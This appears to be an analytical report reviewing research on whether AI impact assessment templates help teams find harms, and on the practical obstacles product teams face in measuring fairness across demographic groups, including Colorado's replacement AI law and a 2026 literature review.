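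Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, the governor signed a replacement that drops both duties, and the original law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

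Colorado's new AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and requires companies to disclose certain information and keep records. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The records might help an investigator reconstruct how an employer used a hiring tool, but the law does not require the employer to assess beforehand whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men.

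## Whether completing an assessment helps people find harms

Supporters of binding requirements and supporters of reflection both assume that completing an assessment helps people notice harms they would otherwise miss. If it doesn't, teams cannot plan fixes for those harms, and regulators will not find them in the form.

Few researchers have directly tested whether completing an assessment helps people find harms. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, such as checklists, templates and software. Most of the evaluations were small studies of how easily people could use the tool. Most did not examine effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal link between using a tool and the result its designers want.

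A tool can be easy to use but ineffective. The HEROS team, for example, might find Microsoft's form helpful but overlook the low-income patients, or notice them and still release the product unchanged. It therefore matters whether a study counted the harms people found, asked whether they liked the tool, or checked what happened to a product.

### A classroom test of three forms

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 university students assess an imaginary product, a realistic video chatbot, during an 80-minute online class. Half assessed a version that interviewed job applicants, and the other half a general-purpose version. They worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of users.

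Each team completed one of three forms. Fourteen students used Microsoft's 2022 template, 12 used a form from Canada's Treasury Board, and 12 used one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Before and after the exercise, each student listed the three issues that the developers most needed to address.

Five students listed stereotyping as a harm for the first time after using Microsoft's template, which covers it under its representation goal (F3). No student who used another form did so. Similarly, several students who used the US form began to worry about children, and only that form had a question about people under 18.

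This is fairly good evidence that a form directs people's attention. If the form had made no difference, all five students would have been in the Microsoft group only about one time in 250. But the students talked in teams, so one team's conversation could account for several of the five. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe their numbers as suggestive.

If a form's questions guide what people notice, people may overlook harms it doesn't ask about. One student complained that the Canadian form had no question about which groups the product might harm most. Microsoft's template asks this, but it does not specifically ask whether past records reflect what people needed, so the HEROS team could complete the template and still miss a mismatch between the two.

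The questionnaire had room for only three issues, so a student who added stereotyping may have dropped something else. The answers are therefore better evidence that students' priorities changed than that they recognized more harms. However, after the exercise some students named issues that nobody had listed before it, such as job losses and the need for records that auditors could check. The students' average concern about generative AI also rose, from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5.

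The study had no group that discussed the product without a form, so 80 minutes of conversation alone might have had much the same effect. It also tested Microsoft's template without the assessment guide. Some students found the template vague about how to reduce harms. The guide, which contains prompts about harms and text on mitigation, might have helped them. Because the product was imaginary, the study could not show whether the students would have changed a real one.

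### Templates that people rated as useful

Two studies from 2024 relied mainly on people's opinions of a template. For the first, *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues developed a report template at a large technology company, working with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. They designed it to cover the information called for by the EU's AI Act, ISO 42001 and a US government framework for managing AI risks.

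To test the format, two people who had worked on an AI companion for meetings answered 32 prompts about it, and the researchers arranged the answers into a report. Eight other practitioners and five compliance experts then read this report and a simpler baseline, spending up to 15 minutes on each. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope than the baseline.

Yet the two reports contained nearly the same information. The new one organized the risks differently, described the product's intended use in a more structured way and added a list of benefits. It also followed the three frameworks that readers had seen summarized beforehand, which probably helped its ratings.

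Bogucka and colleagues measured how complete a finished report seemed, but they did not ask anyone to look for harms. Their result suggests that layout alone can affect how complete a report seems. A clear layout helps reviewers find what they need, but it could also make an assessment look thorough when the team has missed the most serious harm.

The other study looked at researchers at technology companies, whose work often ends up in products. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) designed a 16-question template with 25 such researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company then used it on their own projects for a week. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 11 returned to it at least once.

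The interns rated the template 4.07 out of 5 for helping them identify negative effects, but only 3.67 for helping them prepare mitigations. One intern, who was working on technology for blind people, had assumed that the research could do no harm, but found unintended consequences while completing the template and planned to change the design. Supporters of reflection hope for this outcome, though it is one person's account of a plan.

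All 15 interns would recommend the template to others, but 8 were neutral or negative about using it again because they thought it was too long or did not suit their field. One would have completed it for a project meeting but was less sure about doing so voluntarily. This supports the case for making assessments mandatory.

The study had no comparison group, and Deng and colleagues chose not to analyze what the interns wrote because it would have revealed details of unpublished research. The results show that most interns found the template helpful, but not how many harms they identified or whether 81 minutes with a blank page would have worked as well.

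### Memorable stories for reluctant practitioners

People who volunteer for studies of responsible AI probably already care about it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* focuses on people who do not. Its researchers first spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a company whose governance team provided templates, training and coaching. When asked about possible concerns with a project, one data scientist immediately told them there were none. Another team completed its templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied.

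The researchers thought such people might pay more attention to stories about their own systems. They used a language model to write short stories about harms a particular system might cause, and designed the process to make the stories concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, software schedules elevator repairs according to how often people use each elevator. Only one employee, who is disabled, uses the accessible elevator, so the software keeps delaying its repairs until the elevator traps him for hours.

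In the main test, 29 practitioners looked for harms in their own projects under two of Microsoft's fairness goals, allocation (F2) and representation (F3). Each person worked on one goal without stories, then on the other with stories. The researchers randomly assigned people either memorable stories or plain ones, which a language model had written from a simple instruction.

| Average per person | Plain group, no stories | Plain group, with stories | Memorable group, no stories | Memorable group, with stories |
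|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | n/a | 0.3 | n/a | 1.4 |

Of the four studies of templates and stories, this one offers the strongest evidence about finding harms, because it counted the harms people listed and compared randomly assigned groups. The memorable stories clearly worked better than the plain ones, which hardly changed what people listed. The comparison with no stories is weaker evidence because everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second task.

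The stories worked partly by keeping people at the task. Participants with memorable stories took about seven minutes per harm, compared with four minutes when the same people had no stories. They still found new categories of harm faster than the group with plain stories, at about one every 12 minutes compared with about one every 27.

One participant, who works on code generation, at first thought responsible AI was irrelevant to that field and listed no harms. After reading the stories, the participant acknowledged that a tool could work less well on code written by people who do not use English. Under Microsoft's Standard, that would be a possible quality-of-service problem (F1).

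The counts do not separate harms that participants thought of on their own from harms the stories had just described, and the researchers did not assess how likely the listed harms were. Some of the memorable stories were overly dramatic, so a longer list could include unlikely harms.

The researchers contacted 25 participants two months later, and nine replied. The six who had seen memorable stories described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection and checking labels more strictly. People who had made changes may have been more likely to reply, and nobody checked the products. The study therefore supports only a tentative conclusion about changing products, but a firmer one about noticing harms in a single session.

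### Whether language models widen or replace people's thinking

A language model can also suggest harms directly. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested this in ten workshops with 54 people. Some groups assessed a companionship chatbot, and others software that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half of the workshops had an AI tool that could give hints, suggest harms and mitigations, group ideas and find similar past incidents.

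The tool responded only when someone asked it to. People in the design workshops had found an earlier version intrusive because it offered ideas on its own, and one called it "patronising."

| Ideas recorded | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney software, with AI | Kidney software, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
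| **Total** | **242** | **163** | **138** | **98** |

For the chatbot, groups with AI recorded 48 percent more ideas in total but only 20 percent more risks. For the kidney software, they recorded 10 percent more risks. Most of the additional ideas were benefits and mitigations, so the total overstates how much the tool helped people find harms. The comparison also includes only three workshops with AI and three without for the chatbot, and two of each for the kidney software, so one talkative group could account for a difference of this size in the number of risks.

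Govers and colleagues also asked people who worked in law or AI engineering to rate the ideas. These raters found the chatbot risks from AI-assisted groups somewhat more plausible and more severe than those from the other groups. For the kidney software, they saw no clear difference in plausibility or severity, although the risks from AI-assisted groups were more specific to the product. HEROS is much more like the kidney software than the chatbot, so its team might gain little from such a tool.

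Fewer than a quarter of all the ideas came directly from the AI, which suggests that people did most of the thinking, though the tool may have replaced some of it. If a quarter of the 96 chatbot risks came from the AI, the participants wrote 72 themselves, fewer than the 80 in the workshops without the AI.

That exchange could matter because the participants more often raised risks about long-term effects and society as a whole, while the tool mostly suggested problems with what the AI model could do. A team that relied on the tool might list many technical failures without considering whether hospitals should use the product at all.

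Several participants shared this concern. One thought the tool was "teaching them not to think," and another noticed that the group became less critical of its suggestions when time was short. Many wanted to develop their own ideas first and turn to the AI when they were stuck. Teams would be wise to work in that order, because they cannot easily forget the tool's suggestions after reading them.

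The tool also made participants in the AI-assisted groups more comfortable with using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97 in the other groups), and less anxious about being responsible for it. They had listed more mitigations, which may have reassured them, but nobody had built those mitigations. A team reassured by such a list may be less willing to delay a release.

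A language model may also improve the quality of a written assessment. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 24 AI practitioners without privacy expertise to assess the privacy risks of a product idea. Some used a tool with suggestions from a language model, and the others used a plain document with the same steps. Thirteen privacy experts then judged the assessments.

The experts rated the assessments from both versions as high quality. They found the risks in the AI-assisted ones more relevant, more severe and more clearly explained, and the mitigations more appropriate. Expert judgment is better evidence than participants' own opinions, but the study had no group working without a tool, so it can show only what a language model adds to a structured form and not whether the form itself helps. The study was also about privacy, and a model that suggests privacy risks well might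 be worse at noticing unfairness.

The written assessments contained the model's ideas as well as the practitioners', so the higher ratings do not show that the practitioners understood their product better.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies followed a product after release and compared it with similar products whose teams had not done an assessment. A large company could run such an experiment by randomly dividing its new AI products into three groups:

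- **Form:** The team completes a template but holds no special meeting.
- **Guided discussion:** A trained person leads the team through questions about whom the product might harm, without a form to complete.
- **Neither:** The team spends the same amount of time on its usual product testing.

The groups need equal time because people may find more harms by spending longer on a product, as the study of memorable stories suggests. If the same people work on several products, the company should assign all of those products to one group. Otherwise, they could carry ideas from discussing a product in one group into their work on a product in another.

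The researchers would then measure results at three points. Before development, they would ask every team to list possible harms, and independent experts would judge the lists without knowing which group each team was in. At release, the researchers would compare each product with its original plan to see what the team had changed. Six months later, outside testers would measure the gaps between demographic groups in every product and interview people the products affected.

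The testers must examine all the products in the same way. If the researchers relied on the teams' own reports, an assessment could appear to cause harm, because teams that had learned to look for problems would probably report more of them.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30 percent of the products in the third group had a serious fairness problem, and an assessment reduced this to 20 percent. The researchers would need about 290 products in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Judging by the number of generative AI products Microsoft reviews each year, a company of its size might have enough suitable products.

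The three views predict different results.

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| The form works as well as discussion, and both lead to fairer products than neither | Binding requirements, because a company can easily check that every team completes a form |
| Discussion leads to fairer products, but the form makes little difference | Prompts for reflection |
| Both help teams name more harms, but the released products are no fairer | Self-assessment without accountability, because teams noticed the harms and nobody made them act |

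It would be wrong to withhold an assessment from a product like HEROS for an experiment. A company could limit the third group to products with little potential for harm, though the results might not apply to riskier ones. A company just introducing assessments could do better by choosing at random which departments start first and comparing their products with those of the departments still waiting. Every department would eventually get the assessment, and high-risk products could have a separate expert review in the meantime.

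The company would also need to publish the results, even if they showed that the assessment made no difference. Berman and colleagues suggest learning from the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up to review studies of teaching methods and share the findings. A similar service for responsible AI could let companies compare assessment methods before requiring thousands of employees to use one.

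Researchers could run a smaller test within weeks. They could find a little-known product whose harms came to light only after release, give its original plans to teams in the same three groups, and see which teams predicted those harms. This would score teams against harms that people had actually suffered, but it would not show whether a team would change its own product.

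## Whether product teams can produce the fairness evidence

To measure a possible harm it has listed under Microsoft's fairness goals, a team has to choose groups, find data about them, pick metrics and, for F1 and F2, set a maximum gap between groups. A mistake at any of these steps can make the final figure useless.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues conducted 35 interviews and surveyed 267 machine-learning practitioners for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018). They found that fairness research offered solutions to only some of the problems that commercial product teams faced.

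A later study, *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021), followed teams through most of the steps in Microsoft's goals. The researchers worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager from each team, then invited the teams to two 90-minute workshops to plan a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. Seven teams attended both workshops, and six of those were building language technology, such as chatbots and text prediction.

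The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged the teams to continue planning in between, but none of the teams discussed the topics again until the second workshop. The teams took part voluntarily, so a team whose company required the evaluation might have done more.

### Choosing the groups

Each team thought of many more kinds of people than one evaluation could cover. The teams suggested several ways to choose which to include, but each way could leave out people who were already badly served.

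| Basis for choosing | Who may be left out |
|---|---|
| How severe the harm seems, sometimes multiplied by the number of users | Small groups, and people whose problems the team knows little about |
| How easily the team can get data or fix the gap | Groups the company has never worked with |
| How much bad publicity the gap might cause | People who cannot draw attention to their complaints |
| How much the customer or market is worth | People in less profitable countries or language communities |

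For example, one participant mentioned British English because the team could fix its problems quickly. But British English speakers are unlikely to get especially poor service.

Many participants wanted to consult the people affected, or experts who had worked with them, but their companies usually talked only to customers and users. Teams relied instead on their own members' experience, which works well only if someone on the team has the relevant background, such as speaking a dialect that the product misunderstands.

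One participant wanted the company to give every team a list of groups it had to consider. Teams would not have to start from nothing, and reviewers could check that no team had skipped a group. Madaio and colleagues doubt that a company's list would reflect the needs of marginalized people, since the same business priorities would influence it. The list would also need local versions, because the groups that matter in the United States may differ from those that matter in India.

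### Obtaining demographic data

To compare groups, a team has to know who belongs to each. Most products have no reason to record a user's ethnicity or dialect, and privacy rules often discourage teams from asking. A participant whose team identified skills in résumés did not think the company had "a real approved data collection method" for fairness testing. Existing customer agreements were another obstacle, because some teams would have had to change their data-sharing policies or rebuild part of their software.

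European data protection law generally prohibits using data about ethnicity or health unless an exception applies. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives developers more freedom to use such data to detect bias, but they still have to obtain the data.

Several teams considered asking their own colleagues to volunteer demographic details. This is quick, but employees may not feel free to refuse. The teams would also be testing the product on people who, in one participant's words, "type like us, talk like us."

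Testing on employees can bias the results enough to hide a fairness problem. For example, a speech recognizer might get 8 percent of words wrong for most people and 18 percent wrong for speakers of a certain dialect. If the dialect speakers who work at the company have adapted their speech to the office, the recognizer might get only 11 percent of their words wrong. A test on employees would then find a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 10, and testing more employees would not correct the error.

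*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google and several universities, argues more generally that if the way people enter a dataset makes it unrepresentative, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the team states its assumptions about how that happened. The team above would at least have to write down its assumption that employees speak as customers do, which a reviewer could easily question.

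A better method is to pay people from each group to test the product and let them describe their own background. But teams in the workshops often had no money for this. "Right now we don't have any budget set aside for that," one participant said. Several teams couldn't get funding because their managers wanted evidence of a gap between groups before paying for the evaluation that would reveal one.

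A binding requirement could let the team look for a fairness gap without first proving that one exists, but the company would still have to pay for the work.

### Choosing a metric

Some teams had an obvious metric, such as word error rate for speech recognition, but most did not. A team working on text prediction normally counted how often users accepted its suggestions, but its manager objected that "usage is not a success metric." Someone who finds typing painful may accept a poor suggestion to avoid typing something better. If disabled users accepted more suggestions than other people, the team could conclude that the feature served them better when it served them worse.

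A team's choice of metric can also favor some people's interests over others'. At a company that built fraud detection for money-transfer firms, auditors wanted a strict system that caught as much fraud as possible, while the business side did not want to flag nearly every client. The team eventually sided with the business, and the people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in the discussion. The team's technical manager explained that "the customer defines what is the best metric," and the customer was the money-transfer firm.

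*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* shows that, even with a sensible metric, equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect an unequal world. The following invented figures for HEROS show one way this can happen.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are emergencies | 50% | 10% |
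| Wrong predictions for scheduled patients | 10% | 18% |
| Wrong predictions for emergency patients | 30% | 38% |
| Wrong predictions for all patients | 20% | 20% |

The two groups have the same overall error rate, so HEROS would pass any limit on the gap between them. But in both kinds of surgery, its error rate is 8 percentage points higher for group 2. This doesn't show in the overall figures because group 2 has fewer emergencies, which are harder to predict.

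The paper recommends weighting the results to adjust for such differences. If half of group 2's patients were emergencies, as in group 1, its error rate would be 28 percent. To make this adjustment, the team has to record the type of surgery and decide that adjusting for it is fair, which can be hard. If one group had more emergencies because its members could not afford earlier treatment, adjusting for emergencies would hide part of the injustice.

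### What fairness toolkits leave to the user

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) is a study of 11 practitioners using two toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, for the first time. All had dealt with fairness problems at work. Before the session, they each built a model to decide which students should get extra tutoring, using about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools. In the session, they explored the toolkits for about half an hour and then tried to apply one, thinking aloud as they worked.

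Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring attributes such as sex or address, but none of the seven considered whether other information might reveal those attributes. For example, if girls in the records studied for longer than boys, a model could still partly distinguish them by study time. Removing sex from the test data also prevents a team from checking whether the model works equally well for boys and girls.

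The toolkits also changed the problem some participants were solving. Seven had planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to sorting people into categories because the toolkits gave more help with that. In a tutoring program, this could mean predicting whether a student will pass instead of what grade they will get. A student who just misses a pass would then look the same as one who is far behind and needs much more help.

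Most participants copied example code, and only one tried to reason through the implications of choosing a metric or sensitive attribute. The short session may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would work the same way at their jobs. In a separate survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and only 5 of 31 said their organization had a defined process for fairness.

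More people use fairness toolkits now than in 2022, but they don't always use them well. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review of 161 studies cites research in which practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

### Too few people in each group

Software can calculate an error rate for a group of any size, but the rate is less reliable when the group is small. If a system makes a mistake for 10 percent of the people in a test, the calculated error rate is the same whether the test included 50 people or 5,000.

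| People tested | Mistakes | Measured error rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 9.2% to 10.9% |

The method used to calculate a 95 percent interval captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. With 50 people, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than half to twice the measured rate. The second test has 100 times as many people, but its interval is only about ten times narrower because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

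When a team tests only a few people from a group, one person's result can decide whether the product meets its release criteria. Suppose the system makes mistakes for 10 percent of a large majority group, and the team allows a gap of 5 percentage points. The team then tests 50 people from a smaller group. If the system makes mistakes for seven of them, the error rate is 14 percent and the product passes, but an eighth mistake would raise the rate to 16 percent and the product would fail. With seven mistakes, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 6 points in the smaller group's favor to about 14 points against it.

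To measure the gap between two groups' error rates to within 2 percentage points, when both rates are near 10 percent, the team would have to test about 1,730 people in each group. The same precision for all 24 combinations of four dialects, three age bands and two genders would require about 41,500 people. Collecting more recordings from the same speakers would help much less, because one person's recordings tend to produce similar errors.

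Few teams could run a large user study before every release. One industry expert told the researcher Jessie Smith that a team could not test a model on 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before launch. Another said that results from small user studies varied too much to support firm conclusions.

A team with a small sample can still publish the confidence interval with the error rate and treat a wide interval as inconclusive rather than as a pass. It can also talk to the people for whom the system failed. Eight failures are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they may be enough for the team to learn that the microphone cuts off people who pause while speaking.

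### Setting a threshold under business pressure

A team with good measurements must still decide how large a gap is too large, and it can't determine this from the data. Some toolkits use the "four-fifths rule" as a threshold, a rule of thumb from US guidelines on hiring. Under this rule, investigators look more closely if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

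| Selection rates | Ratio | Gap | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of men, 48% of women | 80% | 12 points | Passes |
| 5% of men, 3% of women | 60% | 2 points | Fails |
| 4 of 10 men, 3 of 10 women | 75% | 10 points | Fails because of one applicant |

The four-fifths rule is only part of a legal test. US guidelines also consider whether a difference is statistically significant, and an employer may be able to justify a practice as necessary for the job. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) criticize computer scientists for building the rule into fairness toolkits without these legal details. If a team adopts 80 percent only because it is the software's suggested threshold, the team has no reason to think it suits the product.

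Many teams settle for what they can get approved. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 experts, 11 from industry and 10 from universities. The study's main example was recommender systems, which choose items such as songs or job advertisements to show people. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), gives a longer account of the interviews.

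The experts described three constraints: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win managers' support. Fairness evaluators often depended on a separate product team, which could ask them to come back in three to six months. They often could not choose the definition of fairness, get demographic data or interview users. One expert said the company thought asking users about fairness was too risky for its reputation, even if the users signed confidentiality agreements. To persuade managers, evaluators chose simple metrics and linked fairness to revenue.

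Smith and colleagues call the result "pragmatic fairness," which means accepting a satisfactory evaluation when an ideal one is not feasible. An evaluator might begin with known problems, compare only a few groups, or wait for complaints on social media. These approaches are reasonable if the alternative is to do nothing, and a team can improve a simple test later. However, a team that waits for complaints finds problems only after they have harmed someone.

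Some of these compromises would also break Microsoft's rules. Experts who could not get demographic data sometimes measured the system as a whole instead of comparing groups, which would not count as an evaluation under F1.

The interviewees were experts, many of whom the researchers knew or reached through other participants. An ordinary product team would probably find the work harder. The researchers also relied on the interviewees' accounts and did not inspect their evaluations, so the study shows why teams compromise but not how often they do or how much accuracy they lose.

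### Why generative systems are harder to measure

No single error rate describes a chatbot, because it might write a job reference, explain a diagnosis or plan a holiday, and a good answer is different in each case. Errors are easier to measure in a speech recognizer, because it has one task and a listener can usually tell whether it got a word right.

The team must choose which requests to test, and the result may depend on that choice. A chatbot could write equally warm reference letters for men and women but give worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect. Testing only reference letters would miss this. Past conversations could provide more realistic requests, but they may be private, and they won't cover new uses that people find after launch.

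It is also less clear whom to compare. If a manager asks the system to write a reference for a nurse, the manager is the user, the nurse is the person described, and a future employer is the reader. The system could serve managers of every background equally well and still describe female nurses less favorably than male ones.

The 2026 review reports that practitioners had trouble defining a fair output because generative systems can produce so many outputs and affect people who are hard to identify. Practitioners wanted to evaluate whole conversations, but most standard fairness software can only check how a system sorts things into categories. A company that builds on someone else's model may have the user data needed for a test but lack the information needed to understand the result, which the model's developer holds.

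The hardest question is whether a measure of stereotyping is valid, meaning whether it measures stereotyping. Smith points out that nobody can observe fairness directly, so every measure depends on assumptions that leave something out.

Suppose a team asks a chatbot for 1,000 references and searches them for words the team considers stereotypical, such as "caring" for women. The search flags 60 references. Readers from the groups concerned then judge the same 1,000 references and object to 50, only 15 of which the search had flagged. The word list therefore missed 35 references that readers found offensive and flagged 45 that they thought were fine.

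If the team then trained the chatbot to avoid the listed words, its score could fall to zero while those 35 references stayed unchanged. With a larger test of 100,000 references, the team would know very precisely how often the chatbot uses the listed words, but no more about stereotyping.

The readers' judgments are not perfect either. Some might object to "caring" in a reference for an engineer but welcome it in one for a nurse, and others might object to both. A team could report how often readers disagreed instead of averaging their answers into one score. It should also check whether the results change when it rewords its requests, because a result that depends on small changes in wording is weak evidence of how the chatbot treats people in general.

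Microsoft's F3 sets no numerical limit. That is sensible if the measures may not be valid, but it leaves reviewers with little basis for rejecting a product that stereotypes people.

### What 161 studies found

The review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the broadest account of responsible-AI work in companies. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions. They kept peer-reviewed studies that collected evidence from people working in industry, which left 161 papers from 2019 to August 2025. Two of the researchers annotated the papers, and the whole group helped develop the themes.

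| Method | Number of studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Observing and questioning people at work | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing their own work. Most participants in the reviewed studies were in Western countries, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for how many papers included Americans, about 80 percent in one place and 38 percent in another.

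Awareness of fairness has grown, which is the most encouraging finding. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work. In more recent studies, even people without responsible-AI duties often described it as important. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. This is better evidence of change than comparing studies of different people.

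The work has also become more routine. Early studies described developers who discovered bias by chance or discussed it informally with colleagues. Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with specialist roles, regular fairness tests and standard documentation. Some companies now count good documentation toward an employee's performance targets. But some recent studies recruited fairness specialists, who are more likely to work at companies with established procedures, so the average company may have changed less than the literature suggests.

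Many of the obstacles have remained the same:

- **Training:** More than 120 papers found that practitioners lacked expertise, including some whose job was responsible AI. Many did not understand the differences between common fairness metrics.
- **Support:** More than 120 papers reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Start-ups had particular difficulty finding time and money for it.
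- **Suitable tools:** More than 100 papers described guidance or software that was too general for the product, the industry or the stage of development. Only 19 proposed something more specific.

These counts show how widely researchers have found each problem, but not what share of companies have it. People usually report some difficulties when researchers ask about them.

In finance, healthcare and recruitment, where laws on privacy or discrimination already apply, organizations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise, and the testing stayed largely improvised. A company that copied a binding rule such as Microsoft's F1 without also paying for data and specialists would probably get similarly improvised testing.

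The review's evidence on solutions is much weaker. Interviews are a good way to learn that a team lacks demographic data or does not understand a metric, but they cannot establish whether a training course, a central data team or a mandatory review would improve measurements. Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments.

Most of the studies also concern predictive systems, so they contain little about teams that build generative products, whose fairness is the hardest to measure. The literature in the review ends in August 2025, a year before Microsoft's redesigned Standard.
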